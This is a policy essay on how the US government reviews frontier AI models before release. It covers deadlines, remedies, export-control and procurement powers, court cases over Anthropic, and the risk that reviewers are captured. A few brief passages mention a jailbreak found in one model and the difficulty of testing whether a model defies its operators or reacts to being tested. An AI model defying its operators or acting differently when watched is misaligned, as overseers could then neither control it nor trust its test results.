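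If staff cuts doubled each agency's average review time to 40 days, only 15% of reviews would finish within 30 days, leaving about 26 of the 30 unfinished. Releasing models by default at the deadline would then make the review a formality. Refusing them by default would delay most new models, since the full review would take 73 days on average, and probably longer as a backlog built up.

Delays cause harm beyond lost sales. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that if the next model fixes a known security flaw, customers have to live with the flaw for another month. An article in War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause pushes businesses and governments towards cheap Chinese models that are nearly as good. That is a strong argument against open-ended holds, but a weaker one against a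 fixed wait, which customers can plan around. The article favours a standing body with real authority rather than the voluntary system.

The default also affects who wants the evaluator to have enough staff. If models are released by default, a government that dislikes regulation can underfund the testing office, and dangerous models will go out without an official's approval. A shortage of testers hurts the companies if the default is refusal, so they can lobby for a bigger testing budget or offer to pay for it, as drug companies did in 1992. They may also lobby to abolish the review. An agency has little reason to hurry when a missed deadline means refusal, as China Mobile's application showed.

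Neither automatic approval nor automatic refusal at the deadline suits every kind of release. A company that hosts its model can still withdraw it after release, so it could release the model to a limited group of customers on day 30 while the testers finish. General release could wait another two or three weeks, but only if an agency stated in writing which test was unfinished and why it mattered. A named senior official would then have to sign a decision within a few days, making someone accountable for the result, which neither automatic rule does.

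If the review deadline for an open-weight model passes without a decision, the default should be refusal, because nobody can take back published weights if a later test turns out badly. According to Nolan's sources, the voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models altogether, so the releases that are hardest to reverse would have no review period.

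## What the government may do after the review

Only an official with the legal power to refuse a release can do so, whether by default or by decision. An evaluator can find that a model breaks into hospital networks, but the finding doesn't authorise anyone to hold the model back. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) treats the evaluator and the authority to act as separate problems. Officials who have a good evaluator but no suitable powers reach for emergency tools designed for something else. Without a credible evaluator, officials who do have the powers may restrict a model because of a claim that nobody has checked.

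### Remedies from mildest to strongest

| Remedy | If the company hosts the model | If the weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the company or to likely victims | Works, but the company can ignore it | Victims can still protect themselves |
| Required fix, such as a new filter | Works for every user at once | Anyone with a copy can leave the filter out |
| Staged release | Works before general release | Too late |
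| Limits on who may use the model | Work if the company can identify its users | Bind cloud companies that offer the model, but not people with their own copy |
| Delay | Works before release | Too late |
| Prohibition | Works | Can stop American companies from offering the model, but not private use |
| Recall | Works within hours | Impossible |

Rasser would match the remedy to the severity of the finding. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer could release it to fewer customers and keep more detailed logs. A dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would justify a temporary restriction, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. On this scale, the technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 would probably have led to a patch, if Anthropic was right that weaker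 models could do the same work. Commerce started near the severe end, with a directive that led to a recall, and turned to milder remedies later.

A company can enforce limits on users only if it knows who they are, and Anthropic had difficulty with this in June. While the restrictions were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That should make a narrower order easier to follow next time.

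Advice is useful because the government can direct it at the people an attacker would target. Ball and Frazier suggest that CAISI pass worrying test results to CISA, whose director could then use the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help local governments and companies find and fix their weaknesses. The director would first have to judge that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would qualify, but the word "specific" makes this doubtful, since the model could help many attackers without any particular attack being foreseeable. Congress could remove the doubt by letting CISA use the fund on the basis of a test result alone.

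Helping victims is also the main remedy left once a model's weights are public. The government can still tell federal agencies not to run the model and try to stop cloud companies from offering it. This would reduce casual use, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own, but it would do little to stop a criminal group with its own servers.

### How far export control reaches

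The strongest power officials used in 2026 comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the Act, BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or comment. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the letter it sent on 12 June.

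Bloomberg published that letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit for a new AI model.

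The harder problem is whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives different answers for a model's weights, its outputs and access to it:

- Weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including those best able to fix the problem.
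- Outputs might count, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could meet that definition. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not reliably block such answers.
- Access alone is the weakest case, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

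Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release of it. According to Harvard Law Review, a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could reply that access to a model leaks its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with much work, turn object code back into readable source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers, but less so for a rival laboratory that Commerce catches sending millions of questions. Commerce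 could write a letter about that laboratory alone.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered such use.

Export control also has gaps that a better letter wouldn't close. It does not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Americans. It also exempts software that is already widely disseminated, so publishing a model's weights may exempt the model. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for weights, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025 without a replacement in place. To stop an American developer from publishing weights, Commerce would probably have to send another is-informed letter before they went online.

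### The other powers, and who holds them

| Legal basis | Who holds it | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Commerce, through BIS | Require a licence before foreigners receive a model | Americans; perhaps hosted access |
| Defense Production Act | The president, with some powers used by Commerce | Put defence orders first; collect information | No clear power to stop a release |
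| Rules on foreign technology in supply chains | Commerce | Block technology linked to foreign adversaries | American models |
| Emergency sanctions | Treasury | Block dealings with foreigners | "Informational materials" |
| Procurement | The Department of War and other buying agencies | Refuse to buy a model or let contractors supply it | The commercial market |
| Voluntary agreement | CAISI and the officials running the June framework | Anything the company accepts | The company can withdraw |

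The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government no obvious way to keep an AI model off the market. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, pay firms to produce critical goods, and gather information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI model testing, in an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a developer to hand over a model doesn't fit neatly under any part of the act. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without limits on military use.

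Commerce's supply-chain powers come from Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American technology. Officials could try using them against a service run by a Chinese developer. According to Harvard Law Review, they are a poor basis for restricting an American model, because the order was meant for imports. Treasury's sanctions reach some cloud services in Russia, but Treasury has no equivalent of Commerce's is-informed letter. The supply-chain powers and the sanctions both rest on an emergency-powers law that bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that this term covers a model's answers, or even its published weights.

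Procurement has the clearest limits. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two purchasing laws. Justice Department lawyers conceded in court that one of these designations did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Secretary Hegseth had announced a broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the government later admitted that no statute supported it. A purchasing ban can still put a lot of pressure on a company. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

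A voluntary agreement can include any remedy in the first table and needs no new statute. It is therefore the most flexible of these tools, but it depends on the company's consent or its fear of what an agency might do otherwise.

Commerce holds the export control and supply-chain powers, so in practice it decides on most models, even though the June order gives it a minor role. The president could partly correct this without Congress by requiring Commerce to consult the order's three lead departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) before sending an is-informed letter about a model.

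### No clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine featured in the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, raised it on 23 June in a lawsuit over losing access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive, which it said was doing "existential" harm to its business.

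Commerce withdrew the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case before the judge decided it, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had not sued over the directive. The government therefore still has the power it claimed in June, and no court has ruled on whether that power is lawful.

The government could reasonably reply that Congress gave Commerce broad authority over emerging technology in 2018, and that a temporary letter about two products is a much smaller step than a tariff on most imports. This argument would be much weaker for a permanent system that required a licence for every frontier model. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, but they conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that such a system would need new legislation. They also warn that agencies' usual rulemaking procedures may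 be too slow for AI.

### Free speech and prior restraint

A rule that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with more suspicion than a penalty after publication. Whether they would treat a rule against releasing an AI model the same way depends partly on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model and the text people use it to write, but not the weights.

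Arguments that publishing model weights is protected speech draw on a dispute from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that the program was speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. On appeal, judges distinguished source code from object code, which only instructs a machine. The appeal ruling isn't binding, and later courts have weighed how much a program communicates against how much it simply performs a task. Weights are closer to object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A developer could still argue that publishing weights lets other researchers study and criticise the model.

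Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to license their release. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing particular research, from an administrative one, such as a licensing scheme. The government can justify a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts are more willing to accept a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to block a film, and that the court must rule promptly. An AI review with a 30-day limit could meet a similar standard. The June directive had no end date and would have been harder to defend.

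Officials can also violate the First Amendment by punishing a company for its opinions. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had blacklisted Anthropic for its opinions. Lin noted that officials were still trying to sign a contract with the company while calling it a danger.

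A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other purchasing law. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The rulings concern different statutes, so the second doesn't overturn the first, but they show that judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute between a developer and an agency.

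### *Ralls* and the right to reply

The best guide to a company's rights in a secret security case is the Ralls dispute over wind farms. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, but neither showed Ralls the evidence.

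The law bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to prohibit a foreign purchase. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nevertheless agreed to consider whether the procedure had been fair. The judge found that Ralls had no protected interest and had received enough process anyway.

The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) reversed that decision. The judges held unanimously that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process because it had not shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence, the law firm Morgan Lewis noted. That November, CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified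 Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of Chinese Investment*. That volume suggests that officials could have told Ralls a good deal without revealing secrets. The ruling still left the president free to reach the same decision after Ralls had responded.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied similar requirements in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The government must give notice, disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply before it applies such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

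Lin applied both cases to Anthropic and showed why letting a company reply also helps the government. The Pentagon gave its reasoning in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic explained in court that it cannot access or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government produced no evidence otherwise. With a few days' notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake before the designation.

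By contrast, the D.C. Circuit's September ruling let the Pentagon act immediately on grounds of urgency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

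In a lawsuit over something like the June directive, the government would probably claim urgency too. It could add that Anthropic had informal notice, since David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that before officials sent the letter, they had asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable 5. But a request to fix a problem is of limited use to a company that has not seen the evidence for it.

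The timing of a decision affects how strong the company's claim is. Ralls had already bought the wind farms, and Anthropic already had paying customers for Fable 5. A developer waiting for permission to release a new model may have a weaker claim. Mark and Scher therefore expect few due-process problems for an approval system, provided the rules state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This is another reason to find problems before release, when the government can act with less risk of a successful lawsuit.

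*Ralls* would help a developer much less if the whole case against its model came from NSA's classified benchmark, because the developer would have little unclassified evidence to rebut. The government could give the developer an unclassified summary of the result and let employees or lawyers with security clearances see the rest.

### Whether courts act in time

Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies' actions. A company can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Lawfare cites *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that courts can hear constitutional claims despite broad limits on review, unless Congress clearly intended to exclude those claims.

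The slowness of the courts is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order against the government, on 26 March. The final judgment did not come until 27 August. In the parallel case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and ruled in September. By 20 November the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

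A preliminary injunction is therefore the only court remedy likely to help while a model is still new. HSF Kramer suggests that companies consider negotiating instead, since Anthropic got its models back within three weeks that way. This is sensible advice for a large company, but if every developer follows it, no court will rule on what Commerce may do.

### A narrow emergency power

Rozenshtein and Rasser both want Congress to replace improvised directives with a defined process. Rasser's version would give a new agency 72 hours to check a specific, credible claim of acute danger. If the check supported the claim, the agency could order a temporary remedy in proportion to the threat. It would then have 30 days to obtain independent confirmation and explain its decision in writing. The government would have to prove its case, the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and the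 company could go to court.

Each requirement would have changed what happened in June. Anthropic could have responded to a written finding, and a proportionality requirement would have made Commerce explain why a patch was not enough. An expiry date would have forced officials to justify the restriction again or end it. With court review, Legion might have received a ruling instead of having to drop its case.

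Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking only one claim, using results it already had from the pre-release review, rather than evaluating the whole model. Anthropic's check of Amazon's finding, which ran the same tasks on other models, is the kind of test that a prepared team could do in that time. Checking a claim that a model will defy its operators would take longer, because testers would have to rule out that the model was reacting to the test.

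Commerce could adopt part of this without waiting for Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urges the department to publish guidance on the threat it is addressing, what would end a restriction, and whether other models have the same weakness.

Letting a restriction expire automatically works well for a hosted model, because the government can restrict the model again if new evidence appears. Automatic expiry is riskier when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. In that case, officials should be able to ask a judge for an extension before the restriction expires, and it should stay in force for the few days the judge needs to decide.

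## Capture and conflicts of interest

Deadlines and court review limit what officials can do to a developer, but they don't ensure that officials use their powers in the public interest. A review is captured when it comes to serve a company, an agency's own mission or a politician instead of its intended purpose. This can happen without bribery. A tester who relies on a company's engineers, an intelligence officer who wants to keep a useful tool and an appointee who knows which companies the president dislikes may all believe they are doing their jobs properly.

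### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Regulators of complicated products need knowledge that mainly the manufacturers have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets some of the manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

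The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing first planned for MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at low speed on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

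A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

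Delegation was only one cause of the FAA's failures with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, and a regulator that did all its own work might have been deceived too. But after the first crash, the FAA knew of the danger. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

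Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and barred managers from interfering with their work. The FAA had taken back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, but in September 2025 it returned part of that work so that its inspectors could spend more time watching the production line.

### How AI developers could capture a review

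CAISI has a small staff and relies on developers for access to their models, and Anthropic has promised to lend its engineers to government testers. Testers should accept the help, because the people who built a model know best how to make it perform. But those engineers also influence which tools the testers connect to the model and which results look worth following up. The testers could repeat a sample of the tests without the engineers' help, but that would take several days of a 30-day review.

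People move between the evaluator and the companies. Much of the expertise in frontier models is in a few firms, which pay far more than the government. A tester who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to be lenient. Banning such moves for two years would reduce the temptation, but many good candidates would then refuse to join an office that already struggles to hire. Keeping testers away from a recent employer's models and making them sell any shares in AI companies would deter fewer candidates. User fees, which pay for much of the FDA's drug review, would also make the evaluator depend on the companies for money.

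Information can also come from a company with its own interests. A report by Amazon researchers led to the restriction on Fable 5, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells competing models. The report may have been sincere, but officials should have checked it before acting, as they should with any tip from a developer's business partner or rival.

Developers can also influence the rules before any review begins. On 4 August 2026, the White House went through its voluntary framework with staff from leading technology companies (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that the White House largely left smaller companies and developers of open models out of the previews. More than 25 organisations from the left and right,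 led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to ask the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories.

The list of invited companies is weak evidence of capture on its own. Officials had to ask the likely participants whether the procedure would work, and few companies build models strong enough to qualify. The framework also reportedly exempts open-weight models, so many of the developers that were not invited may have nothing to submit, and the exemption helps them compete with the invited companies.

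A small company that hosts its own model is in a worse position. It may reach the threshold with its next release without having seen the procedure, while its larger competitors have had weeks to prepare. A review also costs it a larger share of its revenue. If a review takes $5 million of staff time and computing, that is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. A month's delay is harder to survive for a company with only one product.

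Large firms can also benefit as customers. While only selected partners had GPT-5.6, a start-up competing with one of them had to use an older model.

Officials could reduce these advantages by circulating a draft of the unclassified rules to every developer and helping smaller ones with the paperwork. Consultation would take some weeks, and large companies would still send more lawyers. But it would give small developers a chance to object before the rules took effect.

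### Spies, defenders and software flaws

An agency can also distort a review by pursuing its own mission. When American officials discover a software flaw unknown to its maker, they can report it to the maker for fixing, or keep it secret and use it to break into a foreign target's computers. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

A board makes these choices under a charter the White House published in November 2017. Its members come from the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part as a Defense Department agency and also runs the board's secretariat.

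The agency that found a flaw submits it with a recommendation, and other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If the board can't reach consensus, it decides by majority vote, and an agency that disputes the result can take the case to the National Security Council. At least once a year, the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps secret.

The board can vote only on flaws that agencies submit, and the charter leaves out some that the government obtained under agreements with outside parties. These limits apply even though the board's membership seems reasonably balanced between agencies that mainly want safe software and agencies that want to exploit it. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

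Published figures don't measure how often the intelligence agencies get their way. NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. Reuters pointed out that this figure could include flaws that NSA had used before disclosing them. The intelligence director's office later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had kept secret in earlier years, so the yearly reconsideration sometimes changes the result. But the number of flaws that agencies submitted remains secret, so 39 could be nearly all of them or a small share.

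Keeping a software flaw secret can produce valuable intelligence but also do great harm. According to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, NSA spent more than five years using a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. After someone stole the tool, NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Many organisations still had not installed the fix that May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

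NSA has a similar conflict when it reviews an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. A defender wants software makers to have the model early so they can repair what it finds. An intelligence officer might prefer that few others have it for longer, or might want to keep some of the flaws found in testing secret. The Defense Department, which contains NSA, is also a customer for these abilities. The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the department shows that the company's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026.

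There is no public evidence that NSA has delayed a model or kept a flaw for these reasons. It sometimes puts defense first, as in January 2020, when it publicly reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. The risk arises because the June order has NSA both set and apply the threshold, even though NSA has an interest in the result. If NSA held a model back, outsiders could not tell whether it did so to protect hospitals or to use the model first.

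The government could require NSA to tell a software maker within a week about any flaw in its software that NSA finds while testing an unreleased model, unless a civilian official outside the Defense Department agrees to keep the flaw secret. CISA staff could take part in the tests to check that NSA complies. NSA would lose some intelligence, and software makers might receive more reports than they could handle. If a test found 200 flaws, disclosing them all would equal about five years of government disclosures at the 2023 rate. The existing board would struggle to discuss that many one by one, so reporting them should be the default.

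Civilian agencies' missions can also distort a review. Commerce promotes American exports, so it has a reason to favour release. Treasury may protect banks at the expense of smaller businesses that need the same tool. An agency's bias is easier to correct when another agency with the opposite interest sees the same evidence.

### Four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives Commerce's milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being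 willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

Replacing Burns could have been a precaution against capture by industry. A director who had recently worked for Anthropic would have had to either judge its models or step aside from much of the office's most important work. But Commerce knew where Burns had worked when it chose Burns. Federal ethics rules already provide for officials to step aside from cases involving a recent employer, and CAISI's staff that summer included Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A political motive is also plausible, because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right. Either way, Burns's successors had reason to think they could lose the job over a connection with an unpopular company.

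### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The evidence on how the administration treated Anthropic itself is much better, because the company's lawsuit made internal documents public. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not safe or reliable enough for those uses.

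On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but gave them until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If they refused, the Pentagon would either name Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. Calling the company a supply-chain risk is hard to reconcile with calling its services essential.

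On the day of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service".

Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon had not identified it as a supply-chain risk before March 2026. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary responsible for intelligence to assess the risk before a company is designated. The memorandum explaining Anthropic's designation came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic and was therefore assessing a company that was resisting his own terms. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving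 in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Hegseth's argument that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations has some force, but his broad ban on contractors went well beyond what that concern required. Michael told the court that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says Judge Rita Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

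Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim when it ruled on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Even if the majority is right, a lawful decision can come from mixed motives. The same secretary is one of the three officials in charge of the June order's framework and acts through NSA. A developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would therefore be giving its unreleased model to the other party in the dispute. The secretary should take no part in reviewing a developer's model while such a dispute continues. NSA's experts could still report their results, but another department would set the terms of release.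 The review would lose some military judgement, and a developer might prolong a dispute to avoid a strict reviewer.

The evidence of political motives is weaker for the June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the government's response an overreaction. But officials can overreact out of fear rather than for political reasons. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but it had told the government about the model early and agreed to the limits.

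### Approval as a bargaining tool

Political leaders could use a review to influence what models say. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the conservative James Madison Institute a month before the June order, points to China as an example. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American reviewer who starts by asking for protection against cyberweapons could later ask a developer why its model disagrees with federal policy.

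The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares the fear of secret demands on what models may say. Neither gives an example of an American release that depended on a model's opinions. The nearest case is Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which concerns models that federal agencies buy. China's system also began under a government that already censored the internet, and American courts would probably strike down an open demand like this. An unwritten demand would be harder to challenge, especially if the developer preferred to comply and release its model on time.

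A law could limit the review to a list of dangers and require officials to justify in writing, with a test result, each condition they place on a release. Officials would then have no legal basis for demands about a model's politics. The law would need a procedure for adding new dangers, because a fixed list written in early 2026 might have covered hacking and weapons but left out models that defy their operators.

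### Choosing the trusted partners

Officials can do favours more quietly by deciding who gets a model early. A bank that receives a strong hacking model a month before its competitors can repair its systems first. The June order gives no criteria for choosing these trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one. It also imagines a company with investment from the president's family getting approval while a competitor waits. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders who objected would have no published standard to cite.

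Lutnick's list of institutions for Mythos 5 could reflect a sensible effort to protect important systems, a preference for organisations that know people in Washington, or both. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, after consulting NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The criteria could include whether many people depend on the organisation's systems, whether it can fix the flaws a model finds, and whether it can keep the model secure.

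Criteria like these would let a rejected hospital show that it met them and ask for a reason. They would also bring in more applications to check, and a rigid version could exclude a few volunteers who maintain widely used software. Officials should be able to make exceptions if they record why. They should not give political parties or campaigns early access unless they offer it to both major parties on the same day.

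### Whether more agencies make capture harder

The effect of adding agencies depends on what whoever is trying to influence the review wants. A company usually wants approval, while a politician who wants to punish a company wants a refusal. Suppose that each of three agencies independently has a 10% chance of being captured, and that any agency that isn't captured judges correctly.

| Rule | Chance that capture gets a dangerous model released | Chance that capture gets a safe model blocked |
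|---|---|---|
| Any one agency can block | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three can block | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Giving each of three agencies a veto is a strong defence against a company that wants a dangerous model approved, because the company would have to capture all three. The same rule makes it easier to punish a company, because a single hostile agency can block its model. Majority voting gives reasonable protection against both problems.

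The calculation fails if one person can influence all the agencies. In February 2026 the General Services Administration and the government's personnel office cut off Claude on the day of Trump's post. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. Within a week the State, Treasury, Health and Veterans Affairs departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons had all begun removing it or restricting its use. An instruction at the State Department gave "per POTUS" as the reason. About a dozen agencies with different missions acted the same way, and they might do so again in a release review if the president made a preference known.

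Agencies with separate interests can still moderate a policy when the president gives them discretion. By April, Treasury Secretary Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. Axios reported that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos that month despite the Pentagon's designation. If the Pentagon had been the only department dealing with Anthropic, the government might have gone without the model for longer.

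Sharing a decision can also hide who made it. Lutnick signed the June directive, but the head of BIS said assessing the risk was CAISI's job, and nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the analysis. When CFIUS split over U.S. Steel, it sent the case to President Biden without a recommendation.

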